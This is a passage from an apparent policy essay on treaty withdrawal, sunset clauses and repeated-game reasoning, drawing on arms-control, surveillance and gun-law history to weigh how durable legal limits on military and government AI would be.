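Withdrawal from international organizations is rarer still. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) finds 387 cases from 1914 to 2022, three or four a year across 534 organizations, with no upward trend. States were more likely to leave when they were dissatisfied with the organization, when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when their power was declining, which gives a state reason to bargain hard before its influence shrinks further. Populism and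 nationalism did not explain withdrawals in general, and states were no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement.

States often use withdrawal, or the threat of it, to bargain. By some calculations, they carry out only about 10% of their threats to withdraw. The United States gave notice in 2018 that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled the notice before the waiting period ended. About half of the states that do leave treaties eventually return.

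Withdrawal also harms the state that leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, report that firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade a country after it leaves, that other countries are less likely to sign treaties with it, and that it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, argues that withdrawal mostly harms relations with the treaty's other members, who later ratify fewer agreements with the state that left.

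Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's count of withdrawals stops in 2022, before the most dramatic American moves. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the length of the list unprecedented, but note that only a handful of the 66, including the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, are among the roughly ninety formal intergovernmental organizations the United States belongs to.

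The record of treaties in general is not very reassuring about limits on weapons, because most treaties require governments to give up little that they would badly want back if they were frightened. In the summer of 2001, four treaties limited American and Russian missiles, missile defences and conventional forces in Europe. Twenty-five years later, none of them was in force between the two countries. New START, a later treaty, expired in 2026 without either side withdrawing.

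### Three American exits

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences, on the theory that neither would strike first if it could not defend itself against retaliation. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of US withdrawal on 13 December 2001, citing the danger that terrorists or hostile governments would obtain long-range missiles. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

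Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, and in May 2002 he and George W. Bush signed a short treaty reducing deployed warheads. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force. For years the withdrawal seemed to have had few consequences for the United States. In March 2018, however, Putin presented several new weapons, including a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as Russia's response to it.

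The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that violated the treaty. Russia denied this and made its own accusations. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal at the start of February 2019, citing the Russian missile, and officials also complained that China had never been subject to the ban. Russia suspended its participation within a day.

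The US withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took effect on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited. The Pentagon could move this fast because the treaty had banned flight tests and production but not research. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it dropped the promise.

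The Open Skies Treaty let its more than thirty members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. President Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave because Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, and the exit took effect that November. Russia asked the remaining members, most of them American allies, to guarantee that they would not pass data from their flights to Washington. President Biden decided in 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia, unsatisfied with the members' answers, left that December.

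In the last two cases the United States left because it believed Russia was cheating. Leaving was the punishment, and it also ended whatever restraint the treaty still imposed on Russia. Relying on reciprocity to enforce a limit on AI has the same weakness. If the only penalty for a breach is that the other side abandons the limit too, that penalty will not deter a state that would be content to see the limit disappear.

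### Who may take the United States out

The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not mention leaving one. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter recognized the government in Beijing and announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan after the required year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed legislators' consent.

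In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but no five justices agreed on why. Four thought the case raised a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case came too early, because Congress as a body had not confronted the president. Only Justice William Brennan would have upheld Carter's decision on its merits. The treaty lapsed, and later presidents took the outcome as permission. When 32 members of the House sued over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, a federal judge dismissed that case too.

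An American treaty on AI would therefore be harder to join than to leave. Senate approval would take 67 votes if every senator took part, but a president could withdraw from the treaty with a letter. That would be almost as simple as it was for Trump to rescind the Biden memorandum on AI and national security, except that the withdrawal would take effect only after a waiting period.

Congress has tried to limit the president's power to withdraw from treaties. In late 2019 it required the administration to tell legislators 120 days before giving notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. The administration ignored the requirement, and Justice Department lawyers later advised that Congress could not constitutionally impose it. The defence act for fiscal 2024 contains a stronger provision, which forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act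 of Congress, and bars federal spending on an unapproved exit. Its sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who later became Trump's secretary of state.

If a president defied the NATO provision, the Justice Department could repeat its Open Skies argument, and judges might again avoid the question. But Powell's reason for dismissing Goldwater's case would no longer apply, since Congress has now taken a formal position. Senators could attach a similar condition to any future treaty on military AI, which would probably make the treaty more credible than a longer list of prohibited uses would.

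### Leaving before a war, and during one

In the largest recent group of exits, European legislatures voted to leave. The 1997 Ottawa convention on anti-personnel mines obliges its members "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep them. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice. The Polish lower house approved the decision by 413 votes to 15, with three abstentions, according to prm.ua, a Ukrainian news site. The Baltic states had left by the end of December 2025, and Finland left in January 2026. Poland's exit took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

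The five governments pointed to the worsening security situation on Russia's borders. Russia has never joined the convention, so they were not responding to a breach. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a report by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, examines why Finland withdrew. It lists political shifts in Finland and the United States and Finland's demographic and economic situation, but gives most weight to lessons from the war in Ukraine about Russian strategy and tactics. Norway, which also borders Russia, remained a party to the convention.

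Finland joined the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. It now plans to buy a million new ones for €100 million, according to Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*. As the title suggests, the reversal is awkward for a government that wants other states to accept limits on AI.

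Russia did not need to respond, because it was already using mines on a large scale. Ukraine acted next, but it was at war and could not leave as its neighbours had. Under Article 20 of the convention, a state that is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends remains a member until the conflict is over. So Ukraine claimed to suspend the convention instead. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025, and 299 deputies voted for suspension until Russia's aggression ends (Bereziuk, in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*).

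Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen the circumstances when Ukraine joined, that Russia's mines gave the aggressor an unfair advantage, and that the ban restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). The argument has moral force but is weak in law. Russia was outside the convention when Ukraine ratified it in 2005, and a rule against using a weapon "under any circumstances" is meant mainly for wartime. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* similarly finds the move problematic because the drafters had considered wartime exit and ruled it out.

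At their annual meeting in December 2025, members of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention affirmed that its obligations apply at all times, including in war, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine’s suspension not allowed under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia had already formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. A year later Ukraine still described the convention as suspended.

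Suppose being free of a limit is worth g a month to a state, and the state expects to lose 120 (p × C) by breaking it. Waiting out a notice period of N months means giving up N × g, so the state will leave lawfully if N × g is less than 120 and break the limit at once if it is more. In peacetime, with g at 10, six months' notice means giving up 60, and the state waits. If war raises g to 40, the same notice means giving up 240, so the state breaks the limit at once, because it would wait at most three months. A bar on withdrawal during war extends N to the length of the war, which is longer than almost any state under attack would accept.

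The bar on wartime withdrawal led other members to jointly call Ukraine's suspension unlawful, but an objection from Norway or Austria does Ukraine little harm while Russia is attacking it. The bar may also unintentionally encourage states that fear invasion to leave before a war starts, when the need is still uncertain, because afterwards it will be too late. This gave Estonia and Poland a good reason to withdraw in 2025 instead of waiting to see whether they needed mines. A wartime bar on leaving an AI treaty could likewise push the most exposed states to withdraw during the first serious scare.

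### Six months' notice and a software update

After the arms exits, rivals had much more warning than the notice period alone provided, because the leaver still had to build the weapon.

| Exit | Notice given | When the leaver has the weapon | Total warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | December 2001 | First interceptor in Alaska, July 2004 | About 2½ years |
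| United States, INF Treaty | February 2019 | First battery of new launchers, late 2022 | Almost 4 years |
| Finland, landmine convention | July 2025 | Production due to begin in 2028 | About 2½ years at the earliest |

Zaghloul reports that Finland expects to sign its landmine contracts by late 2027 and is restarting domestic production (Newdick 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*).

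A state may be able to abandon a limit on AI authority without such a delay. Many armed drones already use software to follow a target after an operator picks it. If the software can also pick the target, a rule that the operator must approve each strike may depend on one step in the program. Engineers could remove that step in days and test the change in simulation long before the government gave notice of withdrawal. The army would still need to retrain crews and rewrite its procedures, but it could do most of that in private too. The rival's warning would then shrink from several years to the six months' notice required by the withdrawal clause.

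If both sides can switch on the same capability within weeks, lawful exit also becomes less attractive compared with cheating. A state that gives six months' notice will find its rival ready on the day it leaves and gain nothing, while a state that breaks the limit secretly keeps its lead until someone notices. Helfer asks why a government would ever exit publicly when it could cheat in private with little risk of getting caught. For missiles and mines, part of the answer is that factories and test flights are hard to hide, but a software change is easier to conceal. How well others could detect such a change is a verification problem that a notice period can't solve.

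A longer notice period would give rivals more warning but would also make a state in a hurry more likely to break the limit rather than wait. Negotiators could instead let members leave only at fixed intervals, one of the clause types that Helfer describes. This would prevent a sudden exit in a crisis, but every interval would become an occasion for threats. Negotiators could also ban preparation as well as use. The INF Treaty banned testing but allowed research, which let the United States test a missile soon after leaving. A ban on AI that covered only deployment would allow far more preparation.

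Some limits take longer to break. Letting software launch nuclear missiles would require changes to launch systems that take time and leave traces. A treaty requiring six months' notice of withdrawal could work reasonably well for that kind of limit, but it would offer little protection for a rule about how drone operators approve targets, which a state could change quickly.

### Negotiations on military AI

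These choices are still hypothetical, because no treaty in force deals specifically with military AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on arms such as blinding lasers. At the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, the 128 member states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Decisions require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued the existing laws of war are enough (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

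The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this as a significant step forward, and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

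The compromise leaves the hardest question for 2028, but the choice of forum affects how states can withdraw. A member must give a year's notice to leave the convention or one of its protocols, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting is over. A protocol on autonomous weapons would normally inherit those terms. They are stricter than the terms of any of the missile treaties, which may be another reason for the great powers to prefer a voluntary agreement.

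The main voluntary text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first version asked nuclear states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Although the declaration was not binding, the revision dropped this commitment, its most specific, before most of the endorsing states had joined.

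A declaration like this needs no withdrawal clause, since a government can simply stop following it. For example, the United States endorsed the statements from the first two summits on responsible military AI (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, but declined to join the third, in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 governments present signed that one. The United States did not have to give notice, explain itself to other members or wait six months.

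Britain now wants a further agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would seek during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
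- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Most of this concerns companies. Only the first guardrail could easily apply to a government's own armed forces or police, and the announcement does not specify whether it would.

Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it passes its own law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order protects British companies from rules that foreign competitors escape, but it means Britain will ask others to accept limits before it has accepted any in its own law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally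 binding, so either country could block the compact in 2027 or sign it and later ignore it.

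## Expiry dates

A government has to announce that it is leaving a treaty and find the votes to repeal a law, but if the treaty or law has an expiry date, it only has to wait. Lawyers call this date a sunset, and the measure lapses then unless someone renews it. Gersen (2007) writes in *Temporary Legislation* that an overwhelming share of the laws Congress passes limit their own duration.

A sunset clause ends a law unless someone acts to renew it, whether the law grants a power or limits one. Supporters of sunset clauses usually have powers in mind, such as emergency surveillance, where expiry restores the old freedom. But a sunset clause on a rule that forbids an army to let software choose targets favours whoever wants the rule gone. Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens by default, but that this difference is very large because passing any law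 is so laborious.

The earlier example of veto players shows how much the default matters. The president, the House and the deciding senators wanted limits of 20, 40 and 70, and a permanent statute kept the limit at 60. If the statute is due to expire, the alternative to renewal is 0 (no limit), and a president who wants 20 prefers 0 to anything above 40. The strictest limit all three will accept is therefore just under 40. A president who wanted no limit could veto every renewal, and the limit would end unless two-thirds of both houses overrode the veto.

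Gersen recounts that in 1789 Elbridge Gerry, a member of the First Congress, wanted an expiry date on a law that taxed imports, because without one the president or a single house could block its repeal. That obstacle to repeal is an equally good reason not to put an expiry date on a law limiting the government's own use of AI.

### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose a legislature has to renew a limit every few years and has a 0.8 chance of doing so each time. The chance that the limit survives five rounds is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A power with a 0.9 chance of renewal each time has about a 0.59 chance of surviving five rounds.

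| Chance of renewal each time | Still in force after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Powers will often have better odds of renewal than bans, because an agency that uses a power every day can lobby for it and warn of what will happen without it, while few people's jobs depend on a ban. The table also assumes that the odds stay the same at each renewal. Renewal probably gets easier with practice, so a power that starts with the odds in the middle row may move towards those in the bottom row, where the expiry date hardly matters.

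A permanent limit can also end in any period, but only if someone gathers the votes to repeal it. If the chance of repeal is 0.05 per period, the limit has a 0.77 chance of lasting five periods, compared with 0.33 for the limit that needs renewal.

A limit's chance of lasting also depends on the length of its term. A limit that expires every two years faces five renewal votes in a decade, while one with a ten-year term faces one. If each vote has a 0.8 chance of renewing the limit, its chance of lasting beyond the decade is 0.33 with two-year terms and 0.8 with a ten-year term. Long terms are therefore better for limits, while powers are better given short terms because they are then more likely to lapse.

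An expiry date can also weaken a limit before it arrives. Suppose the only punishment for a breach is that the rival drops the limit too, and the rival's restraint is worth 40 a year. With five years left, the loss from punishment, C, is 200, and a 0.5 chance of detection makes the expected loss 100, so a gain of 50 does not justify a breach. With two years left, C is 80 and the expected loss is 40, so the same gain is enough. Expectations of renewal matter for the same reason, and an army that expects a limit to lapse will prepare for its end. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (Iowa Law Review, 2015), which covers fields from homeland security to gun control, treats whether people expect renewal as just as important as renewal itself.

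### Powers that expire

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The renewal debate was particularly intense, according to Gersen, and Congress needed a short extension to finish it. In March 2006 it made 14 of the provisions permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date. One of the two allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, Section 215, let investigators demand business records.

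In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The provision was due to expire in June 2015, and its supporters had to accept an end to bulk collection to get it renewed. Both temporary provisions lapsed in March 2020, when only the House had passed a renewal. The Senate passed a different version in May, but the bill died after Donald Trump threatened to veto it. Investigators could still use the two provisions for cases already under way. The sunset on Section 215 worked as intended, but only after 14 years and a leak. The 14 permanent provisions never came up for renewal again.

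Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is worth much more to the agencies that use it. It lets them obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an automatic repeal date, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, and the government has said more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence brief relies on the programme, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

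Collection under Section 702 also picks up Americans who communicate with the targets, and the FBI can search the collected data for their communications without a warrant. The 2024 renewal wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for these searches into law. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Pressure from the approaching deadline probably explains some of the drop. But Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all of its searches. Renewals can also expand a power, and Goitein said the 2024 renewal let the government demand help from a vastly wider range of companies.

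Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, partly for a reason that had little to do with surveillance. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats turned against an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. The expiry date gave the opposition leverage over a president's choice, but this was not the thorough review that defenders of sunsets hope for.

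Little changed at first, because court orders issued before the lapse stay in force until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally have to show a judge probable cause for each target. A week before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance "if necessary" to fill the gap. If a president signed one, the sunset would have removed Congress's rules for the surveillance without ending the president's claim to the power to conduct it.

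The lapse has also started a dispute over which Congress should decide. Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach a renewal to the annual defence act before the new Congress meets (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants a vote this year, because a renewal in early 2027 would be "a very different 702". Democrats will then control both houses, and opponents of warrantless searches expect to do better. Senator Ron Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). A letter opposing the plan, signed by 27 groups, was announced on 12 November (Demand Progress, 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*). Legislators had not settled the question by 18 November.

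Britain offers the clearest case of a power that expired. In 2006 Parliament doubled the time for which police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge, from 14 days to 28, on condition that both houses renew the longer period every year. They did so until 2010. A coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office that May, renewed the 28 days for only six months while it reviewed the policy, and let the period fall back to 14 days in January 2011. Police had held nobody for longer than 14 days since 2007, so ministers gave up very little. They also didn't have to pass a bill that critics could call soft on terrorism, because the longer period ended automatically when they didn't ask Parliament to renew it.

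In Australia the same kind of clause had much less effect. A 2003 law let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, question people under compulsion and detain them for up to a week, even if it did not suspect them of anything. The law was to expire after three years, but Parliament renewed it for another ten years, and then again. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that legislators would decide the next renewal on political grounds, whatever the official reviewer found. ASIO never used the detention power, yet Parliament did not abolish it until December 2020, in a law that also widened the questioning power.

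### Limits that expire

In September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture for civilians of certain semi-automatic rifles and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Congress set the ban to expire after ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it, by amending a bill that protected gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then voted the amended bill down, and the ban expired that September. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but Congress never passed one.

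So the ban ended although a majority of senators had voted to keep it. Reviving it has been far harder than keeping it would have been. A new ban failed in the Senate by 40 votes to 60 in 2013, and one that passed the House in 2022 never came to a vote in the Senate. Meanwhile Americans bought millions of the rifles, so owners and makers would now lose something under a new ban. In 1986 Congress banned new machine guns for civilians without setting an expiry date. Many of the legislators who let the 1994 ban lapse would have liked to end that one too, but they would have had to repeal it, and Congress never has.

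A limit with an expiry date can still last if lawmakers keep renewing it. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before they changed their voting rules. It is closer to a limit on AI authority than the gun law is, because it restricted governments. Congress wrote the requirement for five years and renewed it four times, the last time in 2006 by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate. But the formula that decided which places were covered still relied on figures from the 1960s and 1970s, and the Supreme Court struck it down as outdated in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013).

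New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021. Russia suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges in February 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. The war in Ukraine explains the suspension better than the approaching end date does. The treaty allowed no further extension, so it ended on 5 February 2026 without either side giving notice or stating a reason.

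Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant reported that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

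In July, Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, complained that the Americans now considered themselves unconstrained. He conceded that Washington was not yet talking about building up its warheads, according to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), a report for the state broadcaster Vesti. But he claimed it had confirmed that it was ready to load stored warheads onto existing missiles and refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Gatilov is an interested party, but the steps he described are the quickest way to exceed the old ceiling of 1,550 warheads, since both countries kept spare warheads throughout the treaty's life. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). At Shenzhen in November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China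 agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), written for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but that agreement does not replace the ceiling.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a limited term but became permanent. After 25 years, a conference was to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons lost some leverage, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. In return, they gained a treaty that would not lapse if members failed to renew it. By then most members had built their security policies around the treaty, whereas no comparable group of states or officials had come to depend on New START.

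### Does a deadline produce a real review?

The classic argument for sunset clauses comes from Alexander Hamilton. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, and in the *Federalist Papers* Hamilton argued that legislators would therefore have to debate the need for an army regularly and vote in front of their constituents. He expected the opposition to raise the alarm if the majority went too far, and he thought that building an army large enough to threaten liberty would take a conspiracy lasting years. Congress has since approved the money repeatedly, and the United States now keeps more than a million people in uniform without much debate over whether it should have an army at all.

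Gersen finds Hamilton's argument plausible but not obviously right. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one and then review it less closely at renewal, so a sunset could prolong bad policy. Even so, Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognized risks, where legislators know least at the start and gain most from a second look. Kysar (2011) disagrees, concluding that sunsets do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

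Research on counter-terrorism laws mostly supports the sceptics. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, record the complaint that a sunset clause is the "spoonful of sugar" that gets bad legislation through parliament. *Do sunset clauses work* (2016) examined two Australian and three British anti-terrorism laws and found sunset clauses ineffective at helping parliament hold the government to account. De Vries and Molloy, in *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*, are a little more hopeful, but only where the review is high-quality and based on evidence.

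*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested whether expiry dates increase support for laws. Its 1,639 respondents, all American adults, read a proposed law on drug overdoses or public health insurance. The law leaned left, leaned right or did neither, and had no expiry date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation. Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The respondents were members of the public in autumn 2019, when Republicans held the White House, so legislators in another year might behave differently. But the finding should worry anyone asked to accept a new power because it is temporary. If the real chance of renewal is 0.98, the power will almost certainly outlast its expiry date.

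American states have also used sunsets for ordinary regulation, setting dates on which agencies or rules lapse. Quandt, in *The economic effects of sunset laws*, summarizes a 2025 statistical study that linked agency sunsets to fairly consistent economic gains, though their size varied a good deal between states. Sunsets worked best where people believed the threat of expiry and where renewal was an active choice, and otherwise the dates became symbolic.

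The main difference between the British and Australian detention limits was who held office. Neither country had much use for its power, and the evidence of that was public in both. Britain had a new government made up of two parties that had opposed long detention, and the annual vote gave it an easy way to end the power. In Australia, the evidence alone did not persuade parliament to act for 17 years. A sunset seems to help people who already want to end a power but does little to persuade others.

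### Expiry dates for AI

Most government uses of AI do not depend on a legal authority that could expire. An American agency can usually adopt a system without asking Congress. Letting Section 702 lapse has an effect because an older law forbids most domestic wiretapping without individual court orders, and that law applies again once the exception is gone. An expiry date on AI authority would therefore need an underlying ban to have any effect. Virginia's 2021 ban on police facial recognition was roughly this kind of ban. If the law that loosened it a year later had included an expiry date, police would have lost the technology whenever legislators failed to renew that law.

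Kouroutakis (2020) argues in *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority* that a sunset clause may suit a new authority if it is a constitutional experiment, or if it is controversial because it may upset the separation of powers. Letting software make decisions that officials used to make fits both descriptions. A legislature could allow a named system to do a specific job, such as ranking visa applications, for two years and require a new grant for any further use. Because an agency can replace the model behind a system overnight, the grant should also lapse when the model changes substantially, even if the two years aren't up. The evidence for the old version may be of little use in judging the new one.

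Renewal should depend on evidence gathered since the last vote, such as the system's error rate in use, how often officials overruled it and whether they were right to. In *Shelby County*, the US Supreme Court struck down a formula in the Voting Rights Act that Congress had renewed without updating the data behind it. Someone other than the agency should collect the figures, and as much as possible should be public. In the Section 702 dispute, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to publish the surveillance court's order of March 2026 within 15 days. It had not appeared by early December, so the public could not read the programme's latest terms while Congress debated it.

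A recorded vote on the renewal alone makes legislators answerable for it, as Hamilton wanted. If the renewal is a clause in the defence act, they can say they were voting for military pay. Separate votes would take up agencies' and legislators' time, and a parliament could not hold one for every minor tool that uses machine learning, but they make sense for uses that can kill, imprison or track people.

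Limits should normally have no expiry date but should still come up for review. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing, and the prohibitions stay if nobody acts. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a yearly review of the Pentagon's directive, which also stays in place by default, but one department controls the review, the evidence and the result. The measures that support a limit can also expire. Congress has required yearly reports on approved autonomous weapons only until the end of 2029, so legislators could lose track of the weapons while the authority to field them continues, much as declared emergencies continue for decades after most people have forgotten them.

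A permanent limit may stay in force after the reason for it is gone, which is a serious objection when the technology changes as quickly as AI does. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every use of force, and machines later become better than people at telling ambulances from troop carriers. The rule would then lead to avoidable civilian deaths, and a single house of Congress or a president could keep it in place out of habit, as Gerry feared with taxes. Gersen's case for temporary laws also applies here, because legislators know least about AI when they write the first limits.

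Regular review addresses part of this, since it obliges someone to notice that the facts have changed. A legislature could also adopt the conditional design that Underhill and Ayres tested, under which a limit ends only when an independent evaluation finds that the system meets a stated standard. The evaluator would face heavy pressure, particularly in wartime, but its report would at least give opponents something specific to dispute. Limits also differ in how much harm a premature end could do. If a rule against inferring emotions from faces lapsed after ten years, legislators could restore it, although they might struggle as much as supporters of the assault weapons ban have. A rule that keeps people in charge of nuclear launch should have no expiry date.

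States that insist on a fixed term in an AI treaty could still avoid the way New START ended by having the treaty renew for another term unless a party objects in writing before the expiry date, as some treaties already do. A government that wanted out would then have to object formally, and the other members would know which government it was.

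## What rivals do and what they can check

A government will find it harder to keep a limit, even one that no legislature has to renew, if it believes its rivals are ignoring theirs. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose between restraint and breach in each round, and breach always gives a player a better result within that round.

### Restraint as a repeated game

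Suppose two states each have a rule that a person must approve every strike. In a period when both keep the rule, each gets 3 points, and when both break it, each gets 1. A state that breaks it alone gets 5, and the other gets 0. If they face this choice only once, each state does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both therefore break it and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3.

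Repetition gives each state a way to punish the other. Let δ (delta) be the weight a state puts on the next period, so that a gain of 1 next period is worth δ today. Suppose each state keeps the rule until it sees the other break it, and then breaks it for good. A state that always keeps the rule earns 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that breaks it earns 5 once and 1 in every later period. Keeping the rule is at least as good if

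3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

If the rival takes three periods to notice, the cheater earns 5 three times before it drops to 1. For a lag of L periods, the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what a state gains in each period of hidden cheating, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls once the rival finds out. With a lag of three periods, δ must be at least the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79. If better AI raises the payoff from breaking the rule while the rival keeps it from 5 to 9, the fraction rises from 0.5 to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75, and the condition is harder to meet.

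| Periods before the rival notices | Weight needed if cheating alone pays 5 | Weight needed if it pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

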